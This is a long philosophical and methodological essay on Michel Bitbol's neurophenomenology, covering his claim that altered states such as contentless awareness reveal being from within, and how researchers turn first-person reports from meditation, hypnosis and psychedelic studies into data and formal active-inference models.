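The complaint about "contingent upon" has a related weakness. Bitbol himself distinguishes two kinds of dependence. Experience depends on the brain "correlationally", while the brain, as an object that people perceive and handle, depends on consciousness "constitutively". During an operation, the patient's brain is an object for the surgeon because of the surgeon's experience. When the anaesthetist increases the dose, the patient's experience changes, whatever the surgeon is thinking. So the patient's experience depends on the patient's brain, and that brain, as a known object, depends on the surgeon's experience. These are different relations, and they don't form a circle. Thompson was describing one of them and didn't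 need to add the other.

Bitbol answers the point about anaesthesia by citing tests in which volunteers received increasing doses of a drug. They lost some of their sensitivity to pain, then the ability to remember events later, and then the ability to respond. Yet events during the deepest stage still influenced how they reacted afterwards. A person who reports nothing may therefore have had an experience and failed to store it, which is a serious problem for any study that treats silence as unconsciousness. But the volunteers' pain changed with the dose, so at least some of what they experienced depended on what the drug did to their brains.

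Bitbol is less persuasive about brain stimulation. Electrical stimulation of V4–V8 can make people see colours, which seems to be more than a correlation. Bitbol replies that experience also affects the brain, because asking someone to imagine a coloured surface alters activity in the same area. A physicalist will say that imagining is something the brain does. Even if Bitbol is right that experience affects the brain, stimulating the brain still changes what people experience.

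Bitbol can still appeal to the distinction between the structure of experience and its presence. The effects of drugs and electrodes show that what we experience depends on the brain. They may not show that the bare presence of experience does, since nobody has a test for an experience that leaves no trace in memory or behaviour. This is a reason to be unsure, but it doesn't support the idea that experience could exist without a brain. The argument about relations and structure doesn't support that idea either. If it works, neuroscience will never explain why there is experience, but we can know that one thing depends on another without being able to explain why, as people once did with the tides and the Moon. Bitbol therefore needs other grounds for his further claim that some altered states reveal being from within, in what Merleau-Ponty called an endo-ontology.

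## What does Bitbol say altered states reveal?

Bitbol argues that if lived experience comes first, some altered states can show us something about being itself, as well as about the brain or the person. He makes this claim on a single page near the end of his 2015 review of Thompson's *Waking, Dreaming, Being*. The book discusses neuroscience alongside Indian and Tibetan writing on lucid dreams, deep sleep, meditation, out-of-body experiences and near-death experiences. Bitbol admires it but thinks Thompson should have gone on to draw this conclusion.

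### Waking as one state among others

Bitbol begins by asking why philosophers use ordinary waking as the standard for judging every other state. Western culture barely has a name for this state beyond "normal". He describes it as alert, awake and aimed at objects, which presents Husserl's natural attitude as a state of consciousness. A person can leave this state by ceasing to be alert, as in sleep or coma. She can also stay attentive but stop taking the objects she experiences to exist independently, as in a lucid dream, where the dreamer knows she is dreaming. Bitbol groups the phenomenological reduction with lucid dreaming, so for him the reduction is itself an altered state.

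Bitbol grants that the natural attitude has served science well, as its technology shows, and objects only to its use in studying consciousness. Researchers who stay in the natural attitude have to treat consciousness as either a set of psychological objects or a property of biological ones, so they assume from the outset that it can be studied as an object. Attending to an object also draws their attention away from the attending, which is what they wanted to examine. Bitbol concludes that each alternative state might teach us something about how to approach the problem. He points out that the doctrines associated with yoga, such as Advaita Vedanta and Kashmir Shaivism, start from a close survey of experience and treat the world of objects as a fabrication or even an illusion. He adds that these doctrines became highly popular across a whole civilisation.

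This is a reasonable argument for considering evidence from other states. But it supports treating them only as equal to ordinary waking, and Bitbol's claim requires some of them to be better at revealing what exists.

### Four interpretations

Bitbol identifies three existing interpretations of altered states. According to the first, a change in brain chemistry produces the state, and whatever the person seems to encounter is a hallucination. Supernaturalists hold that the person has glimpsed a real world behind this one. Bitbol classes both views as "objectivist–realist". He thinks both sides treat the experience as a sign of something else, whether neurons or an afterlife, and so turn attention away from the situation of the person having it.

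Thompson and Bitbol had both defended an alternative that leaves open what lies behind the experience and asks what it means to the person and how it changes them. People who survive a near-death experience often see the world and themselves differently afterward. Bitbol thinks this is reason enough not to dismiss the experience as a mere illusion. He adds that no experience is an illusion in itself, and that only people's later interpretation of it can be mistaken.

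Bitbol adds that some altered states can be understood "positively as revealing a state of being" that thinking and object-directedness hide. He presents this as a further significance of experiences that already matter because they transform people, so one can accept it without giving up Thompson's view.

### Contentless awareness, read four ways

The clearest candidate for such a state is contentless awareness. The Upanishads, a group of ancient Indian texts, distinguish waking, dreaming, deep sleep and a further state called only the "fourth", because nobody had a fuller description of it. Bitbol says one can understand this state as pure awareness, which is clear but has no content, reflection or division between subject and object. The trained people whose reports Thompson uses describe a similar but dull state in deep sleep, a consciousness *of* nothing and *for* nobody. When an expert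 yogi notices this consciousness and later reports it, it becomes the "fourth" state, or what Tibetan Buddhists call clear light. Thompson distinguishes awareness from its contents and from the experience of being a self, and contentless awareness would be awareness without the other two.

Suppose a woman on a long meditation retreat says that for a few minutes her thoughts stopped, the sounds in the room and her body disappeared, and nobody seemed to be there, yet it was nothing like a blackout.

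A neuroscientist might say that her brain stayed awake while the processes that normally represent objects and a self subsided. "Hallucination" is a poor word for this, because someone who hallucinates seems to perceive a thing that isn't there, and she perceived nothing. Her memory or judgement could still be wrong. She may have been briefly unconscious and, as she came round, formed the impression that she had been aware.

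A supernaturalist says she met something that exists apart from her body, such as a soul or an absolute consciousness underlying every individual mind. Bitbol rejects this claim, and he does not object to arguments against the Advaita Vedanta view, which tends to treat consciousness as an absolute.

Someone may care about how the experience changed her. For example, she may be less afraid of dying afterward, or less inclined to believe every thought she has about herself. Those changes matter to her whether or not anyone decides what the state was.

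On Bitbol's additional interpretation, when objects, thoughts and the sense of self stopped during those minutes, she became aware of what had been there all along and is still there when she is washing up. Bitbol therefore describes the "altered" state as "fundamental" and the "standard" one as "overfabricated".

Bitbol seems to mean contentless awareness, though he doesn't say so outright. It fits his claim better than any other state in the review. He describes it as what it feels like to be, before anyone distinguishes one way of being from another, and he complains that Thompson left it until the third chapter, "Being", when it should have come first.

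### Being, described from within

Bitbol takes a distinction between two kinds of ontology from *The Visible and the Invisible*, an unfinished book by Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961), a French phenomenologist who wrote mainly about perception and the body. In the standard kind, "exo-ontology", an observer faces things and lists what exists, such as bodies and perhaps minds or numbers. Merleau-Ponty thought nobody could observe what exists entirely from outside, because the observer is part of it. An "endo-ontology" is an account that someone gives from inside the process of being.

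When a person touches her left hand with her right, she feels the left hand, but she can also feel with it. Merleau-Ponty calls whatever can both feel and be felt in this way "flesh". In the 2021 paper, Bitbol describes flesh as splitting into a side that sees, hears and feels and a side that others can see, hear and feel. He points out that "experience of the flesh" has two meanings, since the flesh is both what someone experiences and what does the experiencing.

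Bitbol calls endo-ontology "a discipline of what it is like to be", and contrasts it with the contemplation of beings. In an ordinary ontology, an appearance is the surface of something that exists behind it, which the philosopher wants to know about. In an endo-ontology there is no such gap, because what appears is being itself. A person could therefore learn about being from an experience even if the experience is not evidence for anything beyond itself.

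Eugen Fink, Husserl's former assistant, went further and wrote that for phenomenology "Being is identical with the phenomenon". Bitbol is reluctant to adopt this as a principle. He says only that, in practice, people have nothing but experience to go on when they say that something exists. He values Merleau-Ponty's ontology because it takes this fact seriously without making it a doctrine. The 2015 review contains no similar reservation.

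### Dzogchen, Hulin and the limits of the claim

Bitbol also draws on Dzogchen, a contemplative tradition found mainly in the Nyingma school of Tibetan Buddhism. Its practitioners try to recognise an awareness they believe is already present, which they call the nature of mind. Bitbol suggests that this is "perhaps" what his altered states reveal. He adds that, in this non-dualist context, the nature of mind is "likely" also the nature of being, as someone experiences it for themselves. With these hedges, he moves from a claim about minds to a claim about what exists. That step works if mind and world are not ultimately separate, as Dzogchen practitioners hold, but Bitbol doesn't argue for that here.

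Bitbol names one modern predecessor, Michel Hulin, a French philosopher and specialist in Indian thought. Hulin's *La mystique sauvage* (1993), roughly "wild mysticism", is about mystical experiences that occur spontaneously, outside any religious discipline. Bitbol credits him with the same reversal, treating the altered state as the fundamental one, but doesn't discuss Hulin's reasons. Spontaneous cases could support Bitbol's claim, because people without training have had less chance to learn what they are supposed to find.

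Bitbol claims only that some altered states can be understood in this way. He says they disclose something "exquisitely proximate", always present and usually neglected, and he denies that anyone reaches a remote or transcendent realm. Elsewhere in the review, he agrees with Thompson that dreams don't reveal another world and that out-of-body experiences give no reason to believe in an "astral body".

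Bitbol doesn't list the states that qualify, but his wording suggests that if thinking and object-directedness hide something, a state can reveal it only to the extent that they weaken. Contentless awareness would then be the best candidate. A near-death vision of dead relatives in a garden would be a poor one because it is full of objects, however much it changes the person who has it.

The end of the review suggests a different test. Bitbol compares liberation, as Hindus and Buddhists understand it, to becoming lucid in a dream. The dream and the dreamer's character in it continue, but the dreamer no longer believes they are real. By this test, a state could be revealing even if it contained objects and a self, provided the person had stopped believing in them as solid, independent things. Bitbol says that the phenomenological reduction is a Western equivalent of this awakening, so a phenomenologist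 practicing it while looking at a kettle would qualify, even though her experience has plenty of content. Bitbol doesn't discuss the difference between an empty state and a lucid one. The difference matters for his claim because becoming lucid in this sense is a change in what someone believes, and it's less obvious that such a change reveals a hidden state of being.

### A new category, or a new way of asking?

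*Bitbol's Phenomenological Ontology*, an entry in Robert Lawrence Kuhn's online survey of theories of consciousness on Closer To Truth, attributes to Bitbol the idea that altered states "may suggest a new ontological category". The entry presents those words as a quotation from Bitbol's 2015 review, but the review doesn't contain them. Bitbol writes there that the radical view would have "amplified the available range of interpretations" of the altered states in Thompson's book. The entry's version of the sentence adds a list of states, from out-of-body experiences to psychedelics, and then the new category. Most likely someone misplaced a quotation mark, which made Kuhn's own gloss look like part of the quotation.

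The gloss is understandable in a survey like this. In *A landscape of consciousness*, Kuhn (2024) set out to collect theories without judging between them, describing each as its adherents do and arranging most of them from the most physical to the least. He says his subject is what consciousness *is*, and a reader with that question will naturally want to know what each author adds to the list of what exists.

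The closest wording in the review is that mature phenomenology becomes "a new form of ontology", a phrase that Closer To Truth also reproduces. This differs from proposing a new ontological category, which adds to the list of what exists. Descartes proposed such a category when he listed thinking substance beside extended substance, and Chalmers does something similar when he adds experience to the basic features of nature. A new form of ontology needn't add anything to the list, because it concerns how people should ask what exists, and from what position.

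Bitbol's writings support the second reading. Inventing a category for whatever meditators find would repeat the mistake he attributes to property dualists, who treat lived experience as one more item on the list of what exists.

Bitbol also uses the term "endo-ontology" outside altered states. Closer To Truth's *Bitbol’s Radical Neurophenomenology* quotes a 2020 text in which he calls it an ontology "for one who deeply participates in Being" and compares it with the participatory realism of the physicist Chris Fuchs. Fuchs is a leading proponent of QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics. In QBism, a quantum state expresses a person's expectations about what they will experience when they make a measurement, so a physicist can participate in this sense without ever having meditated.

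Bitbol is still doing more than recommending a method. He claims that there is a mode of being which is always present and which people usually miss. This is a claim about how things are, and a new way of asking the question couldn't make it true. Kuhn accepts that psychedelic experiences hold insights about ourselves, but he is "almost totally skeptical" that they hold any about the cosmos. Bitbol would reject this distinction, since he thinks that what a person finds at the root of her own experience is likely to be the nature of being too. A reader who accepts the distinction will want to know why the altered states Bitbol discusses reveal anything more than how a mind can be.

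### The argument, step by step

Bitbol doesn't set his argument out formally. It seems to go like this:

1. People have only experience to go on when they say that something exists.
2. Ordinary waking has no special authority on questions about consciousness.
3. In ordinary waking, thinking and object-directedness draw attention away from experience itself.
4. In some altered states, thinking and object-directedness fall away and awareness remains.
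5. The awareness that remains was there all along. The altered state uncovers it and doesn't produce it.
6. This awareness is being as it shows itself from within, and not merely a feature of someone's mind.
7. Therefore, some altered states reveal a way of being that ordinary waking hides.

Bitbol argues for the first three premises from the priority of experience and the criticism of the natural attitude. He takes the fourth from contemplative traditions, mostly through Thompson, and studies of meditators can test at least part of it. He borrows the sixth from Merleau-Ponty and a non-dualist reading of Dzogchen.

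The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which Bitbol assumes. Words such as "hidden", "fabrications" and "self-disclosing" already imply that taking the thoughts and objects away leaves something that was there before. He has some support for the premise, since consciousness is present before anyone thinks about it, and a person can't examine a kettle unless it is already present to her. This makes it plausible that some sort of awareness accompanies every experience, as Lutz and Thompson also hold. But it doesn't follow that the awareness accompanying her experience of the kettle is the same awareness she finds when everything else has stopped.

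If you close your eyes in a dark room, you stop seeing the furniture and see a dim grey field. The grey is another visual experience, the one you have with your eyes shut. Nobody thinks it was behind the furniture all along, even though you only had to remove something to see it. Contentless awareness might likewise be what consciousness is like when a person has stopped dealing with objects.

We can sometimes tell that training has revealed something others miss. Bitbol repeats a finding from Thompson's book that untrained people usually can't distinguish events less than 200 milliseconds apart, whereas trained people can discern events as fast as 10 to 20 milliseconds. This can be checked because a clock shows that there were two events whether or not anyone noticed. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether contentless awareness was present during an ordinary afternoon.

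Bitbol's remark that no experience is an illusion by itself doesn't help with this. The woman on retreat may be entirely right about what those minutes were like, but "This was always here" is a conclusion that she or Bitbol draws from them, and he accepts that such conclusions can be wrong.

### Varela's note

Varela took the other side on much the same question in 1996. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had complained, in a review of *The Embodied Mind*, that training distorts the experience it is meant to describe. In the tenth note of his paper, Varela replied that this would be a good objection if he thought that mindfulness or the reduction exposed a "deeper layer", but that he and his co-authors had never claimed this. He said the reduction doesn't uncover an objective ground, but "it does bring forth new phenomena within the experiential realm".

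Varela and Bitbol both deny that ordinary waking experience is the standard. Varela doesn't put another state in its place, but Bitbol writes approvingly of what happens when an alternative state is "taken as a new norm", and he ends up calling some altered states fundamental. On Varela's view, the woman on retreat had a kind of experience that training made possible, and she learned that consciousness can take that form. This would be a real discovery, and a theory of consciousness might have to account for it, but she wouldn't have learned what her experience had been like underneath for the previous forty years.

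Bitbol could answer that Varela only rules out an *objective* ground, and that a mode of being isn't an object. He could also point to the main text of the same paper, where Varela says that through the reduction consciousness "appears as a foundation" that helps explain how the notions of subjective and objective arise. In 2021, Bitbol quoted Varela's 1976 essay, where Varela says he uses "Being" to mean the same as experience.

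These passages are good evidence that Varela gave experience the priority that Bitbol's radical reading requires, but they don't support the idea that special states disclose being. If being is the same as experience, looking for your keys is being just as much as contentless awareness is, and the altered state has nothing to uncover. So a reader could accept all of radical neurophenomenology and still reject Bitbol's interpretation of altered states. His wording allows for this, since he says that the radical view makes more interpretations available, not that it requires his.

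Bitbol's later account of knowledge makes premise 5 harder to defend. In the 2021 paper, he argues that on Merleau-Ponty's approach, knowing something always changes the knower, and that this change is a change in the knower's experience. He still uses the language of disclosure at the end of the paper, where he describes neurophenomenology as an effort to let Being "reveal itself to itself". But if coming to know one's own awareness changes it, a meditator can't assume that what she finds was there before she began. Varela's talk of bringing forth new phenomena fits this account of knowledge better than the language of disclosure does.

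Bitbol could instead make the more modest claim that every experience has some feature we overlook because we are thinking or attending to objects, and that meditation makes this feature easier to notice. People often fail to notice things that are present in their experience, such as the pressure of a chair, and he does describe the hidden mode of being as "usually neglected". Varela could probably have accepted this claim, which doesn't require contentless awareness to be more real than anything else. To test it, researchers would need detailed descriptions of both ordinary and altered experiences, including a state that seems to leave its subject with almost nothing to describe.

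## How are reports of experience turned into data?

Researchers can compare an experience with a brain recording only after someone has described the experience and someone has decided which parts of the description to count. Neurophenomenologists usually begin by training people to notice how a certain kind of experience unfolds. They then collect reports, identify recurring categories, sort the recorded moments by category, and analyse the physiology of each group separately. Antoine Lutz, Jean-Philippe Lachaux, Jacques Martinerie and Varela published the standard example in 2002.

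### The three-dimensional picture experiment

Four people took part. On each trial they looked for seven seconds at a pattern of random dots with no depth. The experimenters then swapped it for a slightly different pattern containing binocular disparities, which are small differences between the images the left and right eyes receive. When a viewer fuses the two images, an illusory three-dimensional shape stands out from the dots. The participants pressed a button once the shape had fully emerged, and briefly described what the trial had been like. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity throughout.

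The experimenters were mainly interested in the seven seconds of waiting. A person waiting for a picture may be concentrating, planning the weekend or talking to herself. The brain's response to the same picture also varies a good deal from one trial to the next. Lutz and Thompson write that most of this variation probably comes from these changes in the person's state, but that researchers tend to treat it as noise and average it away.

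During training, the participants repeated the task many times, attending both to the shape and to how it appeared. Those who already knew the phenomenological reduction applied it themselves. The experimenter prompted the others with open questions, such as what they had felt before and after the image appeared. One answer described a growing expectation of nothing in particular, followed by a feeling of confirmation when the shape appeared. In another, the image began at the edge of attention, and then the shape swallowed up the attention.

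The experimenters did not hand out a list of categories. The participants worked out their own in conversation with them, and then used these as labels during the recorded trials. What the four sets of labels had in common was how prepared the person had felt, so the experimenters grouped the trials by that:

- In *steady readiness*, participants said they were "present" or "well-prepared", responded at once, and experienced the image as a continuation of what came before.
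- In *fragmented readiness*, they had tried to be ready but were a little tired or distracted, and the image came as a slight surprise.
- In *unreadiness*, the image interrupted them in the middle of a memory, plan or fantasy.

Two participants drifted into unreadiness spontaneously. The other two distracted themselves on purpose, and the experimenters kept those trials separate. One participant also described open attention without active preparation. This contrasted sharply with steady readiness, so the experimenters put it in its own group.

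For one participant, Lutz and Thompson present 154 trials of steady readiness and 38 of spontaneous unreadiness. In the steady trials, the rhythms at the frontal electrodes synchronised early in the waiting period and on average stayed synchronised throughout the trial. Gamma activity, here between 30 and 70 cycles a second, grew stronger as the time of the image's appearance approached. He pressed the button about 300 milliseconds after the image appeared. In the unready trials, no stable pattern of synchrony preceded the image. When the image appeared, synchrony between the front and back of the head largely broke down, a new frontal pattern formed only slowly, and he took about 600 milliseconds to respond.

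All four participants had stronger frontal gamma activity before the image appeared when they felt prepared. The location, frequency and timing of the synchrony differed widely between participants, but each person's pattern stayed much the same over several days. One participant's steady-readiness pattern recurred in three recordings (of 59, 60 and 35 trials), although the participant felt less focused in the third than in the second.

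If the experimenters had averaged the first participant's 192 trials together, his mean response time would have been about 360 milliseconds, which is typical of neither group. Four fifths of the trials were steady, so the average recording would have looked like a weaker version of steady readiness, and the breakdown of synchrony in the other fifth would have mostly vanished. Averaging over all four people would also have blurred the patterns specific to each person.

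This is a good demonstration that reports can be useful, though there were only four participants. They also labelled each trial *after* pressing the button, so someone who noticed that he had been slow, or felt startled, might have called the trial "unready" for that reason. The labels still tracked a difference in the brain from before the image appeared, but sorting the trials by response time might have found some of the same difference without any reports. Comparing the two ways of sorting would show how much the reports added. The self-distracted trials help a little here, because those participants knew their state before the image appeared.

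Averaging can also create patterns that never occurred. *Microcognitive science* (Petitmengin and Lachaux, 2013) discusses recordings from electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy, where the signal is clear enough to read on a single trial. When these patients held a list of letters in mind, activity in the brain's working-memory network came and went, but the average over trials looked continuous. The recordings alone can't explain the interruptions. The letters may have faded from the patients' minds and returned, and asking the patients is the obvious way to find out.

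Lachaux's group has also tried letting patients compare their own experiences with the recordings. Their BrainTV system displays the past ten seconds of activity at a chosen electrode, so a patient can have an experience and then check what the brain was doing. When one patient used it to explore mental images, activity in part of the temporal lobe tracked how vivid the images were. The display can also draw attention to changes the patient hadn't noticed, allowing recordings to influence reports, which was missing in 2002. But it might equally persuade a patient that an image was vivid because the display showed activity rising.

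### Interviewing someone about a single moment

A label like "ready" leaves out almost everything about how an experience unfolds. Researchers who want that detail mostly use the micro-phenomenological interview, which Petitmengin and Lachaux call an elicitation interview.

The interviewer first asks about one particular occurrence. A patient who is asked how her seizures usually begin will tend to give a theory of them, so the interviewer asks about the last one and helps her recall the circumstances until she can go back through it in memory. She describes it from start to finish. The interviewer then takes her through it repeatedly, each time asking about a shorter stretch and moving her attention from *what* she experienced to *how* it appeared.

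In one interview, a woman with epilepsy says that she got off her bike. The interviewer asks why, and she says she knew a seizure was coming. When asked how she knew, she mentions a sensation in her chest, then calls it compression. The interviewer asks her to return to the moment when she was still riding, and she describes the sensation rising gradually from her stomach to her head. The next questions are about when it was in her stomach and how big it was.

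The interviewer adds very little content, and many of the questions repeat the person's own words. But the questions can still be subtly leading. When a meditator says he is listening with his whole body, for example, the interviewer asks how he does this, which presupposes that there is an inner act to find.

After the interviews, researchers compare the descriptions and look for a shared structure. The method is especially good at recovering the order in which parts of an experience occur, which a questionnaire asking only whether each part occurred would miss. In the rubber hand illusion, for example, people come to feel a rubber hand as their own. Most descriptions cover only this end result, but several people interviewed in this way described the feeling of touching and the feeling of being touched moving to the rubber hand one after the other. *Micro-phenomenology of immersion and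 perceived presences under DMT* (2026) reports that people on DMT, a short-acting psychedelic, typically sensed another presence only after a three-dimensional space had formed around them.

Petitmengin and Lachaux estimate that people can describe inner acts as short as a quarter of a second. This is a remarkable claim about memory, and it is plausible only if people can describe their own experience accurately. The interviews also take a long time and need a skilled interviewer, so they are poorly suited to following hundreds of people for a year.

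### Ratings, drawings and questionnaires

Lutz, Abdoun and colleagues, in *An Overview of Neurophenomenological Approaches to Meditation*, arrange the methods for collecting reports from "thick" to "thin". A thick report describes one experience in depth. Thin reports take less effort to collect and give quick answers about features the researcher chose beforehand.

In experience sampling, people answer the same short questions many times, during the experience or soon after it. The simplest version repeats a single question while a machine records brain activity. A more elaborate one, the Lyon Assessment of Meditation Phenomenology, scores 30 features of a meditation session, such as how stable attention was and how real the person's thoughts seemed. Its developers trained participants for an hour and a half before using it throughout a ten-day retreat, because a question about how real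 a thought seems means little to someone who has never paid attention to that. Repeated sampling shows how experience changes over days and which people depart from the general trend. At the retreat, five of the 53 meditators struggled increasingly towards the end, while most were progressing. The method misses anything the questions don't cover, and asking a question in the middle of a state is likely to end that state.

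Temporal experience tracing uses drawings instead of numerical ratings. After a session, the person draws a curve for each of several features of the experience, with time on the horizontal axis and intensity on the vertical. Researchers can divide the curves into short stretches and compare each with the brain recording from the same time. The curves show rises and falls that a single rating would miss. But a meditator who remembers that her boredom peaked "about halfway through" can't place the peak to the nearest second, while the brain recording is timed in milliseconds.

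Standard questionnaires are the quickest method to use, and their results are the easiest to compare across laboratories. Some cover a single experience and are filled in just after it ends. Others cover what a person is like in general, so they measure how people see themselves. Lutz and colleagues cite results from mindfulness questionnaires on which binge drinkers and opioid users have scored about as high as experienced meditators. One likely reason is that untrained people don't understand the items as intended. For example, someone who seldom notices her mind wandering may sincerely report that it seldom does.

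*Now is the time* (2025) describes how researchers can alternate between open interviews, which help them find the features worth measuring, and structured reports, which people can give quickly and often. This seems sensible because the main danger of structured reports is that the researcher has chosen the wrong features, and interviews can reveal this.

### Coding a report

A long interview still has to become something a statistician can use, and this happens through coding. Here is an invented report from a meditator:

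> I could feel my hands on my knees for a while. Then I couldn't have said where they stopped. I wasn't listening to the traffic any more, it was just there. I still seemed to be somewhere behind my eyes. It was nice, actually. Very quiet.

Suppose the researchers are studying how the boundary between self and world fades, and have used earlier interviews to identify six features to look for. They score five from 0 (as usual) to 2 (gone or completely changed), and separately record the sixth, whether the experience was pleasant.

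| Feature | Words in the report | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Body sensations | "couldn't have said where they stopped" | 1 |
| Sense of being the one acting | "I wasn't listening … it was just there" | 2 |
| Way of attending | the same words | 1 |
| Sense of where one is | "somewhere behind my eyes" | 0 |
| First-person perspective | the same words | 0 |
| Feeling | "nice, actually" | pleasant |

The average of the five scores is 0.8, which researchers can compare with a brain measurement. But that number depends on several debatable decisions. Another coder might decide that the meditator had stopped paying attention to the traffic, and give the second feature a 0. So researchers often have two people code the same reports independently, preferably without seeing the brain data, and check how far they agree. The score also leaves out the order of events, because the table doesn't record that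 her hands blurred before the traffic changed.

The six features come from *Self-Boundary Dissolution in Meditation* (2021), a study of 46 experienced meditators by Nave and colleagues. One dimension, the overall depth of dissolution, accounted for 58% of the variation in the coded reports, and every feature except feeling contributed strongly to it. A summary of those five features also matched an overall rating of depth almost perfectly. Researchers analysing brain data can therefore use one number instead of six. Nave and colleagues point out that the results could have been different, since some people might have lost mainly their sense of agency and others mainly their sense of having a body.

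Some of the agreement between features could come from the coding, though. In the invented example, the coder scored two features from one sentence and two more from another, so the scores in each pair would tend to rise and fall together whatever the meditator had experienced. A coder who thinks a report sounds profound might also score every feature a little higher.

### From a description to a formal model

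"My mind wandered, and then I noticed" is a good description, but it doesn't specify what changes when a mind wanders or what has to happen for someone to notice. Computational phenomenologists try to write such descriptions as mathematical models, which forces them to specify both.

Ramstead, Seth and colleagues (2022), in *From Generative Models to Generative Passages*, set out the approach. They use generative models, which specify how hidden causes produce the observations that a system receives:

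p(o, s) = p(o | s) p(s)

Here *o* is an observation and *s* is its hidden cause. The term p(s) is how probable each cause was beforehand, and p(o | s) is how probable the observation would be if that were the cause. The system has to work backwards, from the observation to a belief q(s) about what caused it. In active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, it does this by making a quantity called free energy as small as possible:

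F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

E_q is the average over the possible causes, weighted by the probability q(s) assigns to each. F is never less than −ln p(o), which measures how surprising the observation is under the model, and equals it when q(s) is the best possible belief. The system can also act on the world so that later observations fit its model better.

Ramstead and colleagues match these terms to Husserl's account of perception. The observation corresponds to raw sensory material, the inference to the act of interpreting it, and the inferred cause to the object as experienced. When someone looks at a kettle, the raw material would be patches of grey, the interpretation would be taking those patches as sides of one solid thing, and the object would be the kettle as seen.

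So far the model covers only *what* a person experiences. Lutz, Lars Sandved-Smith and colleagues want to include *how* she experiences it, and for this they give the model "parametric depth", the ability to form beliefs about the settings of its own inferences. One such setting is precision, the weight that the system gives to a piece of evidence. The model then has two levels:

- lower level: p(o, s₁, θ₁)
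- upper level: p(θ₁, s₂, θ₂)

The lower level's settings, θ₁, appear in both lines. The lower level uses them to interpret observations, and the upper level infers them. Suppose a meditator following her breath starts planning dinner. In a model of this kind, the precision of her breath sensations drops, so they barely affect what the lower level infers. The upper level may then infer from the low precision that she is distracted, and raise the precision again. This sequence represents noticing the distraction and returning to the breath. *Metacognitive Feelings* reports that a simulated agent built on this principle, presented as a proof of concept, went through the cycles of wandering and refocusing that meditators describe.

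Ramstead and colleagues deliberately left out how such models relate to the brain. Sandved-Smith and colleagues try to add this in *Deep computational neurophenomenology* (2024). They rely on a result in the theory behind active inference that, under certain conditions, lets one describe a system's internal states either as physical states that change over time or as the beliefs those states encode. A trained participant's report is then evidence about the beliefs, a brain recording is evidence about the physical states, and the model should let researchers predict each from the other.

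Lutz and colleagues illustrate the idea with binocular rivalry, using an example in which one eye is shown a picture of a tempting food and the other a picture of a dull one. An ordinary experiment records only which picture the person sees at each moment. In the proposed version, trained participants would also report how real or tempting the food seemed, and researchers would fit one model to both kinds of report and to the brain recording. If changing a single setting in the model accounted for all of these, that would be more informative than a set of separate correlations. Lutz and colleagues say the approach is still in its infancy.

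The main advantage of a formal model is that it can be wrong in specific ways, whereas a loose verbal account can usually be reinterpreted to fit the evidence. But a simulation whose attention wanders and refocuses doesn't show that people's attention does so for the same reason, because its designers built it to have those states. Modellers also have quite a lot of freedom in how they match mathematics to experience. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (2024) lists the parts of one such model next to their counterparts in Husserl. Two parts, one linking hidden causes to observations and the other describing how causes change, both correspond to "sedimented knowledge", a person's background understanding, so a change in that understanding wouldn't tell a modeller which part to alter. Grush's objection to Varela applies here too, since a resemblance between a formal process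 and an experience doesn't explain why the process should involve that experience. And the models can be no more accurate than the reports that researchers fit them to. Lutz and colleagues therefore count a description as evidence about someone's beliefs only if it is trustworthy enough.

### Why altered states are harder

The methods so far work best when a person can stay alert during an experience and talk about it shortly afterwards. Many altered states don't allow this. The woman on retreat, for example, had a few minutes of contentless awareness. If an experimenter had asked her to press a button when the state began, she would have needed to remember the instruction, recognise the state and decide to move, and by then it would no longer have been contentless. If she had waited until it was over, she would have had to rely on memory, and it isn't obvious how she could judge how long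 the state lasted or what came first. A compromise is to have people report as soon as they come out of the state, and then analyse the recording from just before.

Timmermann, Bauer and colleagues, in *A neurophenomenological approach to non-ordinary states of consciousness* (2023), propose a common framework for studying hypnosis, meditation and psychedelics. In a conventional study, researchers induce a state, give people a questionnaire and look for brain activity that correlates with the scores. Under the framework, researchers would also describe in more detail how people enter the state, and would separate changes in the content of an experience from changes in its structure. In their main example, pain, intensity belongs to the content and how the person relates to the pain belongs to the structure. Two people might both rate a painful stimulus as mild after hypnosis, one because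 the sensation faded and the other because it stopped bothering her. A group average would hide this difference, along with any difference in their brain activity.

Timmermann and colleagues accept that hypnosis and psychedelics can weaken people's ability to monitor their own minds while the state lasts, but suggest that a skilled interviewer can help them examine the experience afterwards. They treat rigorous interviewing as essential and participants' prior training as optional, so the method can be used with ordinary volunteers. However, it relies heavily on people's memories of a time when they may have been observing their minds less closely than usual.

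It is also hard to produce the state in a laboratory, where the brain scanner is noisy, the person has to hold a certain posture, and people are watching and waiting for results. Lutz and colleagues describe a group that worked for years with one expert meditator, first as a participant and later as a co-researcher, and used that collaboration to develop a training programme so that other meditators could produce the same state on demand. This was probably the only practical approach. But those meditators had learned to produce a state that someone had already described, so any resemblance between their reports and that description could have come partly from the training.

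People also often say that they have no words for what happened. Interviewers can ask about one feature of the experience at a time, such as its size, rhythm or location, before asking what it was. Artificially generated images may also help. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) argues that these are now good enough for people to compare with what they saw, and someone who can't describe a hallucination may well be able to say which of several pictures is closest. Images will help much less with states in which people saw nothing.

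People who lack words for an experience are likely to borrow the researcher's. *How to set up a psychedelic study* (Glennon, Bird et al., 2025), a guide by several British research teams, criticises a widely used questionnaire for asking people to what extent they experienced "ego-dissolution", a vague term that presents the change as a loss. Many people describe feeling connected with everything around them, for which "self-expansion" might be just as good a name. From a high ego-dissolution score, researchers can learn that a person's sense of self changed, but perhaps not much about how. Glennon and colleagues recommend micro-phenomenological interviews and experience sampling to find out. Hypnosis is a harder case because suggestion is part of the procedure. A patient who calls a pain mild after the hypnotist has said it will seem mild is repeating the instruction.

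Drug studies are also difficult because participants can usually tell what they have taken. In an ordinary trial, neither the participants nor the staff know who received the drug, so expectations should affect both groups equally. But someone who takes a full dose of LSD will realise it fairly soon, as will anyone sitting with her. Those who realise that they got the placebo may be disappointed, which can make the drug look better by comparison. Glennon and colleagues conclude that the conventional design is often a poor fit and discuss alternatives, such as comparing the drug with another that has noticeable effects, or with a dose of the same drug too low to have much effect.

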